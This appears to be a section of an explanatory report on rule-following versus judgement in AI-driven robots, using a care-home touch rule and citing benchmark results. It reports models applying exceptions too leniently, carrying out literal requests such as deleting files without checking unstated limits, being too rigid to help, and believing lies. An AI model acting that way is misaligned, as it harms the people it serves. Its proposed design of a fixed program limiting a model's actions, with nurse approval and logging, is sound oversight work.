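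Not every model is this rigid. Google's Gemma-4-31B had a gap of 9 points between the two kinds of fact. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had a gap of 67 points when it answered directly and about 1 point when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning doesn't always prevent the failure, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still shows it. Asking about the effect of the new fact before asking for the verdict widened Qwen's gap to 82 points. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unknown how many of the same updates a person would miss.

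### Written exceptions that a model applies too freely

A designer might try to make rules less rigid by writing the exceptions in English and letting a model apply them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. For each one, a model read a numbered policy and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. In the first of three levels, the rules stand alone. The second adds exceptions, which override other rules in certain circumstances, and conditions, which make other rules stricter. The third expresses a similar set of rules in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so that the model cannot rely on familiar safety categories. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

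| Model | Separate rules (about 16 per policy) | With exceptions and conditions (about 29) | In an invented framework (about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply policies | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

An exact match is a harsh test, because one mistake among 29 rules counts as failure. If a model judged each rule independently and was right 96.3 per cent of the time, it would get all 16 rules right in about 55 per cent of cases and all 29 right in about 34 per cent. GPT-5.5's results were close to these figures, so much of its fall between the first two levels could come from the longer policy. Exceptions were still the largest source of error at the second level for most models.

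The typical mistake was to apply an exception that did not hold. A model would focus on one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and miss other parts of the conversation that ruled it out. It might then excuse a breach of the original rule. This is too lenient, and it is worryingly similar to the False claim case, where the word "seizure" matches an exception but the resident's calm behaviour rules it out.

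GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these studies, and their developers have since released successors. The scores describe the first half of 2026 and may already be out of date for the best models. They also have no human benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how trained reviewers would perform.

### Limits that a request leaves out

The touch rule is a ban with unstated permissions. Many requests have the opposite gap and don't mention things the speaker would forbid. For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 such requests to an assistant on a simulated iPhone. "Delete old documents to free up space" does not cover work in progress or files without a backup. Turning on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment may need an exception for emergency contacts. The assistant could find these limits by searching the phone, but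 it could not ask the user questions.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5 per cent. The models were usually too lax, carrying out the literal request without checking the calendar, the backups or the current settings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed, so the scores reflect performance on hard cases and don't measure how often an assistant would delete the wrong file. Letting models think for longer hardly helped, adding about 1.5 points for the two that gained.

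Failing to buy the flour and deleting the wrong files both come from reading instructions too literally, which makes a ban forbid too much and a request permit too much. In SafePyramid's exceptions, by contrast, the model departs from a rule on too little evidence. A designer who trains a model to be more flexible about bans should therefore check that it has not also become easier to persuade that a ban doesn't apply.

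### The case for judgement and the case against it

The main attraction of relying on a model's judgement is that it can cover exceptions nobody wrote down. The written forms of the touch rule all left gaps, such as the resident who stops breathing in an armchair, and the designer could fill each gap only after noticing it. A model trained on a lot of text about choking, falls and live cables doesn't need a separate entry for each, and DiSorbo and colleagues' result on new scenarios is some evidence that good judgement in one setting carries over to others. The daughter can also keep her own sentence, which she can read and correct.

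A designer who leaves exceptions to a language model's judgement gives up formal proof that the system will follow the rule. A verifier needs a formula that specifies when contact is allowed, and the designer relies on judgement because nobody has written one. The designer can test the model on cases, including the daughter's six, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the model will handle a seventh case correctly.

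A model's judgement also varies with things unrelated to the resident, whereas a written rule stays the same until somebody edits it. The answer can change between runs, as with the trained models, or with the order of the questions, as in DERELAB. It can change a great deal when the home updates its software. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, GPT-5 scored 44.9 per cent, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 20.5 and 33.7 per cent.

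The last objection is that people lie. In DiSorbo and colleagues' airline scenario, a customer whose ticket allows no changes says they must go home early because their father is entering a hospice, and the agent has only the customer's word for this. Training a model to match people's answers in such cases presumably teaches it to believe callers, as people mostly do. That may be right when a lie costs an airline a fare, but the visitor in False claim wants the robot to hold a man down, so believing a lie there could do more harm. None of these studies measured whether the training that made models less rigid also made them easier to deceive.

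### A model that proposes and a rule that limits

The designer does not have to choose between a fixed rule and a model's judgement. In a mixed design, the model proposes that an exception applies, and a small fixed program decides how much the robot may do about it. For the care home it could work like this:

1. The arm stays away from people unless something releases it.
2. The model watches the scene and may propose contact, giving its reason.
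3. The program lets the robot make light contact, of no more than 60 newtons and for a limited time, on the model's word alone.
4. Anything stronger, such as lifting or chest compressions, also needs a nurse to approve it, and the program calls one.
5. The robot records the proposal, the reason and what it did.

The program sorts contacts by how much harm they could do, not by which exception they fall under, so the model can still use its judgement. If the program required a listed exception before every contact, the model could never help in a situation nobody had foreseen.

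The designer can now prove something. Let *approved* be true when a nurse has agreed to stronger contact:

*always* (*force* > 60 → *approved*)

Like the proof of a plain cap on force, this proof requires no information about people or about the model. The verifier allows for every proposal the model could make, so the proof still holds if the model is updated or its instructions change, as long as the rest of the equipment works.

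| Case | A mistake the model could make | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Proposes steadying a visitor who is walking normally | Touches the visitor lightly for no reason |
| Road | Proposes nothing | **Stands still** |
| Fall | Proposes nothing | **Leaves the resident on the floor** |
| Collapse | Takes a sleeping man for an unconscious one | Calls a nurse, and may touch him lightly |
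| Refusal | Hears "leave me" as "help me" | May touch him lightly, but does not lift him |
| False claim | Accepts the visitor's story | May lay an arm on the resident, but cannot pin him down |

The fixed program limits the damage from loose mistakes but does nothing about rigid ones. This is a serious gap, because the flour study and DERELAB both found models too rigid. The designer can close part of it by keeping the written exceptions alongside the model. If the robot's sensors detect a car bearing down on a resident, a fixed rule makes the robot take hold of the resident regardless of the model's output. If anybody is on the floor, another rule makes it call a nurse. The model can then add help that nobody listed, but it cannot block help that the daughter has already approved.

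Response time is another reason not to leave Road to the model. A car at 30 kilometres an hour travels nearly 17 metres in two seconds, and the long reasoning that closed Qwen's gap takes time. A few seconds matter much less when a resident seems confused or is struggling with a door.

The tests also suggest how to ask the model for its proposal. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the related exceptions beside it, its exact matches at the second level rose from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent. Asking a narrow question such as "is this person choking?" is therefore probably safer than giving the model the whole rulebook. Since DERELAB's models tended to repeat answers they had already given, the robot could also ask each question afresh with all the current facts, instead of asking the model to revise its earlier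 answer.

The record of proposals gives the designer cases that neither the daughter nor an interviewer thought of. Suppose the model proposes contact because a resident's scarf has caught in a lift door, and a nurse confirms that the proposal was right. The designer can show the daughter that case and, if she agrees, add it to the fixed rules.
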